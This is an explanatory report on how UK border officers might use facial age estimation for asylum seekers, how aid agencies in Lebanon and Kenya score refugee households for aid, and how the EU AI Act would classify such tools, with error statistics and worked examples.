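The Home Office says officers will make the final decision, but this protects a child only if the officer notices when the software's estimate is wrong. Officers already misjudge many ages without software, and a hard journey can make a face look older, which can mislead both. Here, a false positive is a child treated as an adult, and a false negative is an adult treated as a child.

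### How officers decide now

The Home Office's staff guidance, *Assessing age* (2026), adds conditions to the rule that two officers must independently judge a person to be significantly over 18. There must be little or no evidence for the claimed age, and the second officer must be of a senior grade and either meet the person or watch them dealing with others. A photograph is not enough, because lighting, exposure and camera quality can change how old someone looks.

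The Home Office does not define "significantly over 18" as a number of years. It does say that appearance and demeanour must not be the only basis for a decision in borderline cases, such as someone who could be between 16 and 20. Officers give anyone who does not meet the test the benefit of the doubt and treat them as a child for the time being.

Officers consider height, build, skin, facial hair, voice, posture, eye contact and attitude. The guidance attaches caveats to nearly all of these signs. Suppose Yonas lands at Dover with weathered skin, has not slept for two nights, and avoids the officer's eyes. He may look older than he will after a few days of food and rest, and he may have learned that direct eye contact is rude.

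### What each mistake does

If Yonas has no money and two officers decide that he is significantly over 18, he goes to adult accommodation, under the Home Office's *Standard Operating Procedure Age concern referrals* (2026). He also enters the adult asylum procedure. There, according to Jha, he would lose a responsible adult at his interview, a more generous benefit of the doubt when officials assess his story, and attention to kinds of persecution that specifically affect children. Some children have faced criminal charges after officers took them for adults, according to *Lost Childhoods* (2025), a report by the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities.

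The Home Office doesn't detain most of the people it assesses as adults. If it breaches the legal limits on detaining children, the detention is unlawful even if officers reasonably believed the child was an adult, and the department may have to pay damages.

Officers can also mistake an adult for a child, and POST warns that such an adult could pose a safeguarding risk to the children placed with them. The Home Office accepts that giving people the benefit of the doubt creates this risk, and tells officers to make their doubts clear to the local authority so that it can take precautions. There appears to be no public count of adults who have harmed children after such a placement, so the two dangers are hard to compare. But staff in children's services can watch an adult whose age they doubt, while a child in adult housing may have nobody looking out for them.

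Officers also can't avoid the problem by accepting every migrant's stated age. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration wrote that some migrants lie about their age and that making no initial assessment would encourage more to lie.

### How often officers are wrong

The inspectorate reviewed 100 initial age decisions from 2023–24. According to Jha, local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people in that sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age* gives the figure as 22 out of 38. The two accounts would agree if nine of the 38 cases were still undecided, but neither confirms this.

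These 29 people are not a random sample of those whom officers treat as adults. Each of them came to a local authority's attention after the border decision and got a result. Someone who really is 25 has less reason to seek an assessment, and a boy who looks 15 is more likely to get a social worker's help. EIN reports that Home Office guidance limits referrals by staff in asylum accommodation to people who look "childlike" or are highly vulnerable. The sample therefore probably overstates the share of all "adult" decisions that are wrong. It is also small. Even if it were random, this result would be compatible with a true share from about 58% to 88%.

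Jha cites a larger count from a report by three charities, which found that the Home Office had wrongly assessed more than 1,300 children as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. In 2026 the Home Office published detailed outcomes for the first time, according to EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics as Helen Bamber Foundation warns*. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, had separately collected figures from 85 local authorities.

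| Period | People counted | Found to be children | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 (inspectorate's sample) | 29 treated as adults, then assessed by a local authority | 22 | 76% |
| January–June 2024 (63 local authorities) | 493 referred from adult housing or detention, with a result | 262 | 53% |
| 2025 (85 local authorities) | 1,454 referred from adult housing or detention, with a result | 755 | 52% |
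| July–December 2025 (Home Office) | 1,885 treated as adults | 326 so far | 17% |

The 17% looks much better than the other figures mainly because it covers everyone whom officers treated as adults in those six months. Of these 1,885 people, 936 had no fuller assessment, and 377 cases were still pending. If the pending cases were among the 949 people who had a fuller assessment, only 572 had a result, and 57% of those were children. If the pending cases were separate, all 949 had a result, and 34% were children.

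So if the later assessments were right, at least 17% of the "adult" decisions in that half-year were wrong. The true share is probably below the 50% or so that local authorities find, because people who are really children are more likely to reach those authorities. Social workers can also misjudge age, but they have more information than border officers do. The Home Office says that officers decide "at pace, often with limited or incomplete information".

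Poor working methods add to the errors. According to EIN's account of the inspection, none of the officers making these decisions at Dover were dedicated specialists. Inspectors saw some sensitive questioning and well-reasoned decisions, but also adversarial interviews, reliance on generic physical traits, and too much attention to whether the person seemed truthful, which should not be considered at this stage. In *Inspection report published* (2025), chief inspector Bolt wrote that the Home Office had accepted all eight of his recommendations.

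Officers also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. GMIAU, an immigration advice charity in Manchester, quotes the inspectorate's finding that senior managers "did not accept that there was any learning to take" when local authorities found someone to be a child. The guidance tells officers to draw on their experience of young people whose ages the Home Office has accepted. If officers wrongly turn away 17-year-olds who look older, that experience will not include them, even though officers use it to judge what a 17-year-old looks like.

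### When a second opinion helps

The Home Office says the software will let officers "test their judgement against an estimate with known limits to its accuracy". This is a reasonable argument, because an estimate doesn't depend on whether an officer is tired or suspicious of someone's story, and testers can measure its errors in advance. But a second opinion corrects mistakes only if it is right in the cases where the first is wrong.

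Suppose officers doubt the ages of 500 children and 500 adults. Working alone, the officers and the software would each mistake 20% of the children for adults and 20% of the adults for children. If their errors are independent, a child whom the officer misjudges is no more likely than any other child to be misjudged by the software. Both will then be wrong about 20% × 20% = 4% of the children, or 20 of them.

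Now suppose that the journey has left 100 of the 500 children with worn, older-looking faces. The officer and the software each misjudge 80% of these children but only 5% of the other 400. Each still makes 80 + 20 = 100 mistakes. But now they are both wrong about 65 children, 64 with worn faces (80% × 80% of 100) and one of the others (5% × 5% of 400).

How much this matters depends on how officers use the estimate. The table assumes that errors about adults are independent in both versions.

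| The person is treated as an adult if … | Children treated as adults, independent errors | Children treated as adults, worn faces | Adults correctly treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| the officer thinks so | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| officer and software both point to an adult | 20 | 65 | 320 |
| either of them points to an adult | 180 | 135 | 480 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the effect of "assistive" software depends on how officers use its estimates. If a person is treated as an adult only when the officer and the software agree, the software keeps 80 of the 100 misjudged children from being treated as adults when the two make independent errors, but only 35 when worn faces mislead both. It also moves another 80 adults into the children's system. If a high estimate is enough to make an officer treat someone as an adult whom they would otherwise have treated as a child,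 the software increases the number of misjudged children whether or not the errors are independent.

Agreement with the software can also make officers overconfident. The Home Office expects the software to give front-line staff "greater confidence". In this example, that confidence would be justified if the officer and the software made independent errors, because only 20 (6%) of the 340 people whom both class as adults would be children. If worn faces mislead both, 65 of 385 (17%) are children, hardly better than the 20% when officers judge alone. The officer sees the same agreement in both situations and cannot tell how reliable it is.

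Real errors probably fall somewhere between the two versions. The Home Office warns officers that a long journey can age a face, and its testers saw signs that this also affects the software's estimates. The Helen Bamber Foundation says existing evidence shows "similar patterns of errors" in human and AI judgements of age. But an officer can hear a boy's voice and watch how he behaves, while the software has only his photograph, so they will not always make the same mistakes. The Home Office does not appear to have published any test of how often officers and software misjudge the same people.

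The software could also weaken the existing check. The two officers are supposed to reach their views independently, but the second must have at least as much information as the first. If the first officer sees an estimated age of 23, the second will presumably see it too, and a wrong estimate could sway both. The estimate would also come from a photograph, and under the guidance photographs are too unreliable for the second officer to use alone.

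### Do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium fears that this bias will lead officers to give facial age estimates too much weight. Experiments in other fields give some support to that fear, though not all of them find the bias.

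In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on a standard scale with advice from what they believed was an AI system. After ten X-rays with correct advice, the researchers showed them 40 more and gave wrong advice on 12. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong advice, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Border officers are in some ways worse placed to catch wrong advice, because they aren't age specialists and seldom find out whether they were right.

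*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a more reassuring result from three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants, including 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But in the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had just made them more alert to discrimination.

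The Dutch experiment compared two sources of advice, so its participants could have trusted both too much, while the radiologists' results show how far accuracy can fall when advice is wrong. Neither experiment involved border officers or age estimates. The stereotype finding still matters at Dover because the software overestimates the ages of many African teenagers, and an officer who tends to see them as older than they are may be less likely to question a high estimate.

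### The recommendation tool the Home Office already uses

Immigration staff in Britain already use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches records and suggests which cases they should act on next, and how. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests.

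The documents show that IPIC processes data about people's health and vulnerabilities, along with detention records and location data from electronic tags. They do not show how the tool uses the health data. It might lower a sick person's priority for removal, for example, or flag that they need care, but the Home Office has kept the details of the rules secret.

Privacy International also found that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it, because officials must explain only their rejections. Officials also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. The group argues that staff with targets and backlogs will be tempted to accept recommendations without much thought.

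The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office's account of IPIC at length. The department says IPIC follows rules written by staff, is "not trained" and makes no automated decisions. It says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It adds that accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system, and that it checks a random sample of results every year.

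The two sides also disagree about what the tool is used for. Privacy International says training materials mention returns and bail conditions. The Home Office says staff use IPIC only to choose which cases to progress, not to decide on removal or bail. The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's account, but the case was about whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, and the decision gives no figures on how closely staff examine recommendations.

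Requiring officials to explain why they reject recommendations can help managers find and correct faulty rules. But nobody explains the acceptances, so a wrong recommendation that an official accepts leaves less trace. The most useful evidence would be the share of recommendations that staff reject, and how often they accept one that later proves wrong. Neither figure appears to be public. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which Privacy International filed with the ICO in August 2025, objects to what it calls "design nudges" towards acceptance. There is no public sign of a decision yet.

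IPIC is only indirect evidence about age decisions, because officials use it to sort cases, not to judge a person in front of them. But the same department will design the screen that shows officers an age estimate. If officers have to write a justification to overrule an estimate of 22 but can click through to follow it, a busy officer at Dover has a reason to follow it.

### Using an estimate only to raise doubt

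The Home Office could reduce these dangers by how it uses the software. In July 2025 the minister responsible proposed using it when officers are "unsure whether an individual is aged over or under 18", or when they do not accept the age a person claims. Under the current rules, however, an officer who is unsure should already treat the person as a child until a local authority has considered the case. A low estimate would leave the person in the children's system, so only a high estimate could change where they go, and that change would be a mistake if they are a child.

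The software would be safer if it were used only after both officers had independently concluded that someone was significantly over 18. An estimate near or below 18 would then give them a reason to reconsider, while a high estimate would not count as further evidence that the person was an adult. This is the rule in the table that requires both the officer's judgement and the software's estimate to indicate an adult. Under this rule, the software could not cause a child whom officers would have protected to be treated as an adult. However, more adults would be sent to local authorities, which would need enough staff and housing for them. The Home Office says that people will get the benefit of the doubt, but it has not committed to using the software only after officers reach their conclusions.

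Its planned trial on live cases could show whether officers catch wrong estimates, but only if officers record their own view before they see the number. Researchers could then count how often an estimate changed a decision, in which direction, and how often the change was right. They would need to show estimates in only some cases, chosen at random, and have social workers assess everyone's age without knowing the software's result. These assessments would have to include people whom both the officers and the software classed as adults, because a shared mistake would otherwise stay hidden unless the person managed to reach a local authority.

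## How do aid agencies score refugees' vulnerability, and whom do they miss?

Aid agencies can't check every refugee family's income, so some predict how poor a family is from facts they already hold, such as its size and its members' ages. In Lebanon, such a formula missed about a quarter of the households poor enough to qualify. In Kenya's camps, families' rations now depend on which of four categories they are in, and nobody has published how often a family is in the wrong one. Leaving out a household that qualifies for aid is called an exclusion error, or false negative, and including one that doesn't qualify is an inclusion error, or false positive.

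### Predicting what a family spends

Lebanon had taken in about 1.5 million Syrian refugees by 2018. UNHCR and the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, treated a household as "severely vulnerable" if it spent less than $87 per person a month, the amount the Lebanese government considered the minimum for survival. But they did not know what most households spent.

A proxy means test fills that gap with a prediction. Most require staff to visit every household and note its furniture and appliances. Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues tested a version that needed no visits because it used the register UNHCR already kept (*Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, 2020). The agencies used the model to direct over $380 million a year in cash and other aid. Three of the researchers worked for UNHCR in Lebanon.

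They started with a survey of 4,364 refugee households, which had reported their spending in April and May 2018. They matched each household to its entry in the register and looked for traits that went with high or low spending. The register covers family size, age, sex, disability, education, year of arrival, district and the work people did in Syria, among other things. The model has this form:

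log(spending per person) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + error

Each *x* is a trait, each *b* is its weight, and the error is what the traits don't explain. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of spending, a trait changes predicted spending by a percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount.

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors. With dozens of traits, it can fit chance patterns among the surveyed households. Altındağ and colleagues therefore used lasso, which limits the total size of the weights and drops traits that add little. To set the limit, they repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the survey and tested it on the remaining tenth.

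Cash aid raises a family's spending, so the model could wrongly classify a family already receiving aid as no longer needing it. To avoid this, the researchers set the weights on current aid to zero when choosing recipients for the next year.

### A worked example

The researchers did not publish the weights, so the ones below are invented, but they raise or lower predicted spending in line with the published results. Households with low predicted spending tended to be large, with many dependants and few men of working age.

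Amal is a widow with four young children. Karim and his wife are in their thirties and have no children.

| | Amal | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Number of members (−0.08 each) | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Share who are men aged 18–50 (× 0.4) | 0 | +0.20 |
| Share under 15 or over 60 (× −0.2) | −0.16 | 0 |
| Predicted log of spending | 4.34 | 4.94 |
| Predicted spending per person | $77 | $140 |

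The formula puts Amal below the $87 line and Karim well above it. But suppose Karim has found no work in Lebanon and the couple actually spend $60 each, while Amal's brother sends money from abroad and her family spends $95 per person. The formula has then made an exclusion error for Karim and an inclusion error for Amal. Every fact in the register is correct, so neither family could fix the result by correcting its data.

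The formula ranks all households by predicted spending, and the agencies help the poorest first until the budget runs out. UNHCR's main cash programme paid $175 a month to about 33,000 families, and a similar WFP programme reached about 23,000. Altındağ and colleagues put the number of households to be targeted at about 110,000, so the two programmes together could cover only about half. Even a perfect formula would have left out some 54,000 households, many of which got food aid instead. If the money ran out at a predicted spending level of $70, Amal would get no monthly cash, although the formula rates her as severely vulnerable.

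### How many poor households does the formula miss?

Measured against the $87 line, the model left out 26.7% of poor households (the exclusion error), and 30.9% of the households it selected were not poor (the inclusion error).

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 households are poor. The model would select about 530 households, 366 of them poor and 164 not, and would miss the other 134 poor households. The model is much better than random selection, which would miss about half the poor. But it misses the very poorest almost as often as it misses the poor in general. Altındağ and colleagues found that in a programme covering half the population, the poorest tenth would get 15.3% of the aid, compared with 20% under perfect targeting, so nearly a quarter of the poorest tenth would get nothing.

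A second test found similar error rates. In July 2018, survey teams visited 521 households not used to build the model, and its error rates among them were between 29% and 30%. But errors rise when a programme can serve only a small share of the population, so the figures for the $87 line probably understate how many of the poorest families a smaller budget would miss.

More elaborate methods did not help much. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, cut the exclusion error to 23.1% but raised the inclusion error to 39.1%. Visiting every home would have lowered each error by about two percentage points, to 24.3% for exclusion and 28.6% for inclusion. The visits would have cost about $5 million, enough to support more than 2,300 extra families, roughly as many as the visits would have saved from wrongful exclusion. Adding one question about housing type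 to the register would have reduced the errors by about as much.

### Why 67,500 complaints do not give an error rate

In 2018 UNHCR told refugee families by text message whether they would receive cash. Families it left out could object through a call centre or at a reception centre. UNHCR received 67,500 grievances in September and October and added 2,740 families to the programme from January 2019, according to its *Outcome Monitoring Report*.

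Dividing one number by the other gives 4%, but this does not mean that the formula was wrong 4% of the time, or right 96% of the time. To get in, a family had to meet three conditions:

- The formula already rated it as severely vulnerable.
- It received no cash or food aid, or had just lost it.
- It matched one of the profiles that the programme typically leaves out and that put a family at extra risk.

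The first condition matters most. The complaints round could help Amal if the money ran out before it reached her place in the ranking, but it could not help Karim, because the formula had wrongly placed him above the line. It could not correct any of the exclusion errors that Altındağ and colleagues measured.

UNHCR reserved only some of its places for people who complained, so how many it added depended partly on the budget. One family may have filed several of the 67,500 grievances, and the count leaves out families who never complained.

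The added families still suggest whom the ranking tends to miss. They had 4.7 members on average, compared with 8.3 in families the formula selected. Ten per cent had a head of household over 60, compared with 1%, and 56% had no working member, compared with 36%. Some of the difference reflects the profiles UNHCR chose to look for. But large families also rank near the top because they spend less per person, and an elderly couple who cannot work may rank too low.

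UNHCR and WFP's guidance, *UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance*, distinguishes households that meet the criteria but miss out, for example because their data are out of date, from vulnerable households that the criteria leave out. Karim belongs to the second group, and an appeal can help him only if the reviewer is allowed to consider more than the formula.

### A randomised comparison of four methods

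WFP has since run a trial in Lebanon to find out which way of choosing recipients works best. The trial covered poor Lebanese households, not refugees, who may differ in their savings, access to work and the help they can get from relatives. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of WFP and a research partner, describes what happened when funding cuts forced the agency to shrink a food parcel programme from 58,501 households to 25,160.

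The researchers randomly divided the households into four equal groups and used a different method in each to choose the 43% who would keep their parcels:

- a proxy means test that predicted spending per person
- one that predicted a food consumption score, based on how often a household eats different kinds of food
- one that predicted a broader measure, combining spending, food consumption and ability to cope with shocks
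- a points system, with weights that came from a survey of 28 local experts

Sixty-one percent of the households would have kept their parcels under some of the four methods and lost them under others. Women headed 53% of the households selected by the points system, compared with 25% to 32% of those selected by the three formulas.

Yet the four groups ended up about equally well off on average in food, mental health and income. Every group got the same number of parcels, so a better method could raise a group's average only by moving parcels to households that benefit more from them, and losing a parcel had a small average effect on the food consumption score. The choice of method could still matter to a family that lost its food under one method and would have kept it under another.

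The points system also seems to have cut off the wrong households more often. Of the households it cut off, 38% had below-median wealth, compared with 30% under the formulas. Some 56% of them appealed, compared with 50% under the spending formula and 52% under the food formula. Under all three formulas, households that kept their parcels were still skipping meals and borrowing food more than those that had lost them, which suggests that they had been worse off to begin with. The points system did not show this pattern. Baliki and colleagues conclude that it was less precise, but acknowledge that it may instead have chosen the households that parcels helped most.

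They recommend combining methods and prioritizing households that several of them select. Among households that lost their parcels, 62% of those that three methods would have kept appealed, compared with 50% of those that no method would have kept. This supports the recommendation only weakly, because half of the households that every method rejected also thought the decision was worth contesting.

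About 52% of the excluded households appealed, but WFP had reversed its decision in fewer than 1% of cases by June 2024, and another 2% succeeded later. As in the 2018 complaints round, the low success rate does not show that the original decisions were right.

### What losing the parcels did

Because households were assigned to a method at random, the researchers could compare families who lost their parcels with similar families who kept them. After about six months, those who had lost them were spending $13.42 more a month on food, which replaced only about 40% of the value of one parcel. They did much of this extra spending on credit. Their food consumption score was 3% lower, and they ate fewer pulses, a cheap source of protein.

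An index of harmful ways of coping, such as eating less or borrowing food, was 4.3% higher among these households after six months and 8.7% higher after a year. Their life satisfaction also remained lower. The one-year figures probably understate the harm, because by then 74% of the households due to lose their parcels had received three months of emergency cash during the conflict with Israel.

Households that three of the four methods would have kept on assistance were the least able to buy replacement food. This is some of the best evidence for targeting, because it shows that the same loss hurts some families more than others and that data can help identify those families. WFP gave 960 households six months' notice of the loss, but they ended up no better off than those who had about a month, probably because they had little to save.

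### Kenya's move from equal rations to four categories

More than 700,000 refugees live in Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma camps and in Kalobeyei, a settlement next to Kakuma. Until August 2025, everyone there was entitled to the same ration. As donors cut funding, that ration fell from 60% of WFP's minimum food basket in January to 32% in June and July, the lowest ever in the Kenyan operation, according to WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025*.

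WFP, UNHCR and the Kenyan government then introduced "differentiated assistance", which sorts households into four categories. Category 1 is for highly vulnerable households and Category 2 for those with limited ability to meet their needs. The agencies consider households in Category 3 partially self-reliant and those in Category 4 self-reliant. The table shows rations as a percentage of the minimum food basket.

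| Period | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| December 2025 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| February–September 2026 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In its August brief, WFP (2025) reported that the first distribution under the new system reached 69% of the refugees in the camps. AllAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid* reports that the change cut off a third of some 300,000 refugees in Kakuma. The researchers Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck wrote the article, according to Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre. At the time, a Category 1 ration was worth $8 per person a month and a Category 2 ration $4.

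New donations paid for the later increases. WFP (2026) announced the 80%, 60% and 20% rations in February and said it would need more money to maintain them after September. At that point, 60% of the refugees still faced crisis levels of hunger or worse.

### Did a formula assign the categories?

In April 2025 the government entered refugees into the Enhanced Single Registry, its national database for social protection. WFP (2025) said in its June brief that it and UNHCR had used the registry's household data to "refine" the categories. An update on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, describes the data as demographic and socioeconomic.

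A computer could easily apply some of the criteria. According to the development magazine D+C, Category 1 includes households headed by a child, an elderly person or a disabled person, and others with many dependants. It makes up about 29% of households in Kakuma.

This makes it likely that a set of rules or a scoring formula did at least part of the sorting. The word "refine" also suggests that the agencies already had a provisional list. But no public document appears to give the weights, the thresholds or the number of cases staff decided by hand. Nothing public shows that the agencies used a trained model, or even a regression like the one in Lebanon.

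The Oxford researchers list single mothers among the people in Category 1, yet they interviewed Louise, a single mother with young children and no job, who was in Category 3. The rule may have been more complicated than they describe, or her data may have been wrong. She has no way to find out, because the agencies have not published the full criteria.

### Protests and complaints

On 28 July 2025, before the first distribution by category, demonstrations in Kalobeyei turned violent. Refugees were due to learn their categories that month, but rations for everyone had also just fallen, so the protests cannot be attributed to the categories alone. The Oxford researchers write that police killed at least two people during protests against the new system. Joljol Yahya, a refugee and researcher who has lived in Kakuma for more than ten years, says the number of deaths is unconfirmed. He reports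 that protesters burned down a food distribution centre and that the authorities imposed a weeks-long curfew.

Refugees who disagreed with their category could complain through a joint recourse mechanism. WFP says more than 12,000 complaints followed the categorisation. Some evidently succeeded, since the agency planned an extra distribution in September for households that the mechanism had moved to a higher category. It does not appear to have published how many households were moved up or how long they waited. Without those figures, it is even harder to judge errors from these complaints than from the Lebanese ones.

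Yahya's account is less favourable. He writes that refugees had little say until after the system was designed, and that there was no structured, accessible or timely way to appeal. He found it hard to file a complaint himself because he had no job and no income. Refugees can hardly go to court instead, since UN agencies have legal immunity.

UNHCR and WFP recommend in their guidance that households be able to have their category reviewed. WFP also advises setting money aside in advance for households whose appeals succeed, because a successful review is of little use if no food is left. When funds are short, holding back this money makes the first round of rations smaller.

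### Should everyone get the same?

WFP's argument for the categories is that limited food should go first to those who need it most. A rough calculation shows what was at stake in August 2025. If 29% of the people in Kakuma were in Category 1 and a third were in Categories 3 and 4, about 38% were in Category 2. Sharing the same food equally would have given everyone about 19% of the minimum food basket:

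0.29 × 40% + 0.38 × 20% = 19%

On these figures, the categories doubled the ration of the most vulnerable and made almost no difference to Category 2. The remaining third went from 19% to nothing. An elderly person who cannot work and has no relatives might not survive on 19%, but a family with a shop might manage without a ration.

Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck doubt that many such families exist. They argue that almost everyone in Kakuma is poor and that families who have slightly more are expected to share it, so feeding them wastes little. But putting a vulnerable family in the wrong category can leave it with no food aid. They add that sorting people takes constant surveys, checks and appeals, which use up money that could buy food. None of the refugees they spoke to supported the new system, whatever their category, and one mother said, "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful."

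Other evidence supports their description of the camps. WFP itself found that 67% of refugee households in Kenya could not meet their basic food needs and that 82% depended entirely on aid. A February 2026 survey by IMPACT Initiatives (2026) found that household spending was still well below the minimum needed. Altındağ and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a proxy means test wrongly excludes more people when households look alike on paper, and a camp where nearly everyone is poor comes close to this.

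The argument about sharing is weaker because, if neighbours share reliably, a family in the wrong category will also get some food from them, and targeting does less harm. But the researchers found that sharing was breaking down, partly because households had little left and partly because offering food could reveal which category they were in. Their interviews also cannot show how often the categories were wrong, although they suggest that mistakes were common.

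The case against the August 2025 rations is strong. The agencies stopped rations completely for a third of the people in Kakuma, where there are very few jobs, using a classification with no published error rate. Giving somewhat more to people who cannot work is much easier to defend, as long as everyone else gets something. WFP moved in that direction when it restored a small ration to Category 3, though Category 4 still gets none.

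### Telling the budget cut from the errors

Budget cuts would have caused much of the hardship in the camps even without the categories. WFP stopped cash transfers in June 2025, two months before the new system began. Innovations for Poverty Action (2026), a research organisation that followed the cuts around Kakuma, calls this a complete cut to cash assistance. A shopkeeper told the Oxford researchers that these transfers had paid for about 90% of what he sold, and that he had since closed his shop. Sterck and Bruni, cited by Baliki and colleagues, found a large drop in food security and spending among refugees in Kenya after a cut in cash aid.

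When large numbers of refugees began leaving for South Sudan, WFP blamed the budget for this too, calling the departures "a direct result of global funding shortfalls", TRT Afrika reported. In the same article, UNHCR acknowledged that some refugees were worried about the categories. Both probably contributed, since the funding shortfall led to the categories, which determined who lost the most.

The two can be separated for a single family. Suppose Yonas had stayed in Kakuma with two younger sisters and his grandmother, who heads the household. They belong in Category 1, but an error puts them in Category 3. At $20 per person, a full ration for the four of them would be worth $80 a month. The table assumes that food prices stay the same.

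| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ration | $80 | $80 |
| Ration in the right category | $32 | $64 |
| Ration in the wrong category | $0 | $16 |
| Loss from the budget cut | $48 | $16 |
| Loss from the wrong category | $32 | $48 |

A family correctly placed in Category 3 gets a smaller ration because the agencies decided to distribute food unequally. A better formula or a fairer appeal would not change that, but more funding or equal rations would.

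In August 2025, Yonas's family lost more from the budget cut than from being wrongly left out of Category 1. By February 2026 the family was better off, but it was losing three times as much from the error as from the budget cut. A family wrongly left out of Category 1 loses more when the agencies can give that category more food.

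## What rules bind the authorities that use these tools?

The European Union has the most detailed rules for AI in migration, but their main duties do not start until 2 December 2027 and do not bind authorities in Britain, the United States or Kenya. Data protection law already applies in Europe and covers simple formulas as well as AI, but its main limit on automated decisions does not apply when an official plays a real part in the decision.

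### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act bans a few practices outright and imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. Four of the high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* concern migration:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- tools that assess whether someone entering a member state poses a security, irregular-migration or health risk
- tools that help officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications, including the evidence
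- tools that detect, recognise or identify people, other than by checking travel documents

The list leaves out age and vulnerability, so tools that assess them are covered only if they fit under another heading. Annex III also covers systems that use biometric data to infer "sensitive or protected attributes", and EU law protects people from age discrimination. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to determine eligibility for essential benefits.

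The table shows how the duties would probably apply if an EU country used the tools described in earlier sections.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads visa applicants' chest X-rays | Probably | It assesses a health risk |
| Epidemic-risk rules in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system | Depends on how officials produce the indicators | Matching a traveller to a written rule is not AI by itself |
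| Facial age estimation | Probably | It infers a protected attribute from a face |
| BoneXpert, which Finland uses in asylum cases | Unclear | The migration list does not mention age, but the result may count as evidence or biometric categorisation |
| A regression formula that ranks households for public aid | Unclear | The use is on the list, but a simple regression may not count as AI |
| A random forest that does the same job | Yes | It is a trained model that helps decide who gets benefits |

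A government cannot avoid the duties by paying a private clinic to run the X-ray software, because the list includes tools that others use on an authority's behalf. It could avoid them by using software that does not judge individuals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of software that flags a whole flight as a health risk so that officials test everyone on board. That software is not on the list, but it would be high-risk if it picked out particular passengers for tests.

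### Does an "assistive" tool escape?

Calling a tool "assistive" does not remove it from the list. The European Commission's draft bases classification on a system's purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The Commission notes that an officer who makes the final decision may still rely too much on a lie detector's output.

There is an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk and do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must do one of the following:

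- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from past patterns of decisions
- prepare material for an assessment

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health or behaviour. Software that transcribes an asylum interview can qualify, but not if it also marks contradictions in the interview as a credibility problem. The supplier decides whether its own product qualifies, though it must document its reasons and register the system.

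Suppose an EU country used facial age estimation only after two officers had judged Yonas to be an adult. The exemption for software that merely improves a completed human decision should not apply, even if the supplier claimed it, because the age estimate could lead to Yonas being moved to children's housing. The Commission's example of such exempt software corrects the grammar in a finished decision without changing the outcome.

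Jha argues that describing the British age estimation tool as "assistive" puts it outside most of the rules meant for high-risk AI. The description would make little difference under the EU's AI Act. The Home Office avoids the Act's duties because Britain is outside the EU. But the officer's role matters a great deal in UK data protection law.

### Does a fixed formula escape?

A fixed formula is much more likely to fall outside the AI Act, unless an authority combines it with AI. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a Commission guide, describes a system in which an AI program finds which routes and seasons had high rates of overstaying, and an ordinary rules engine then applies those findings to named travellers. The combined system is high-risk, even though neither part is high-risk alone.

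The same reasoning could apply to the ETIAS rules. If AI helped to find the risk indicators, the whole arrangement would probably be high-risk. If officials wrote the indicators from ordinary statistics and the software only looked for matches, there might be no AI system to regulate. The guide lists AI that computes health-risk flags during travel authorisation as high-risk, but this does not establish whether the ETIAS software is AI.

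Statistical formulas are harder to classify as AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some uses of established methods such as linear regression. In the Lebanese study of cash aid, a regression and a random forest both made many errors, and neither was clearly better. If a European authority used them to allocate benefits, the Act would cover the random forest but might not cover the regression.

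This gives authorities a reason to choose simple formulas, which a lawyer can read more easily than a random forest. That could benefit the people they screen, but only if the authorities publish the formulas.

### What the duties require

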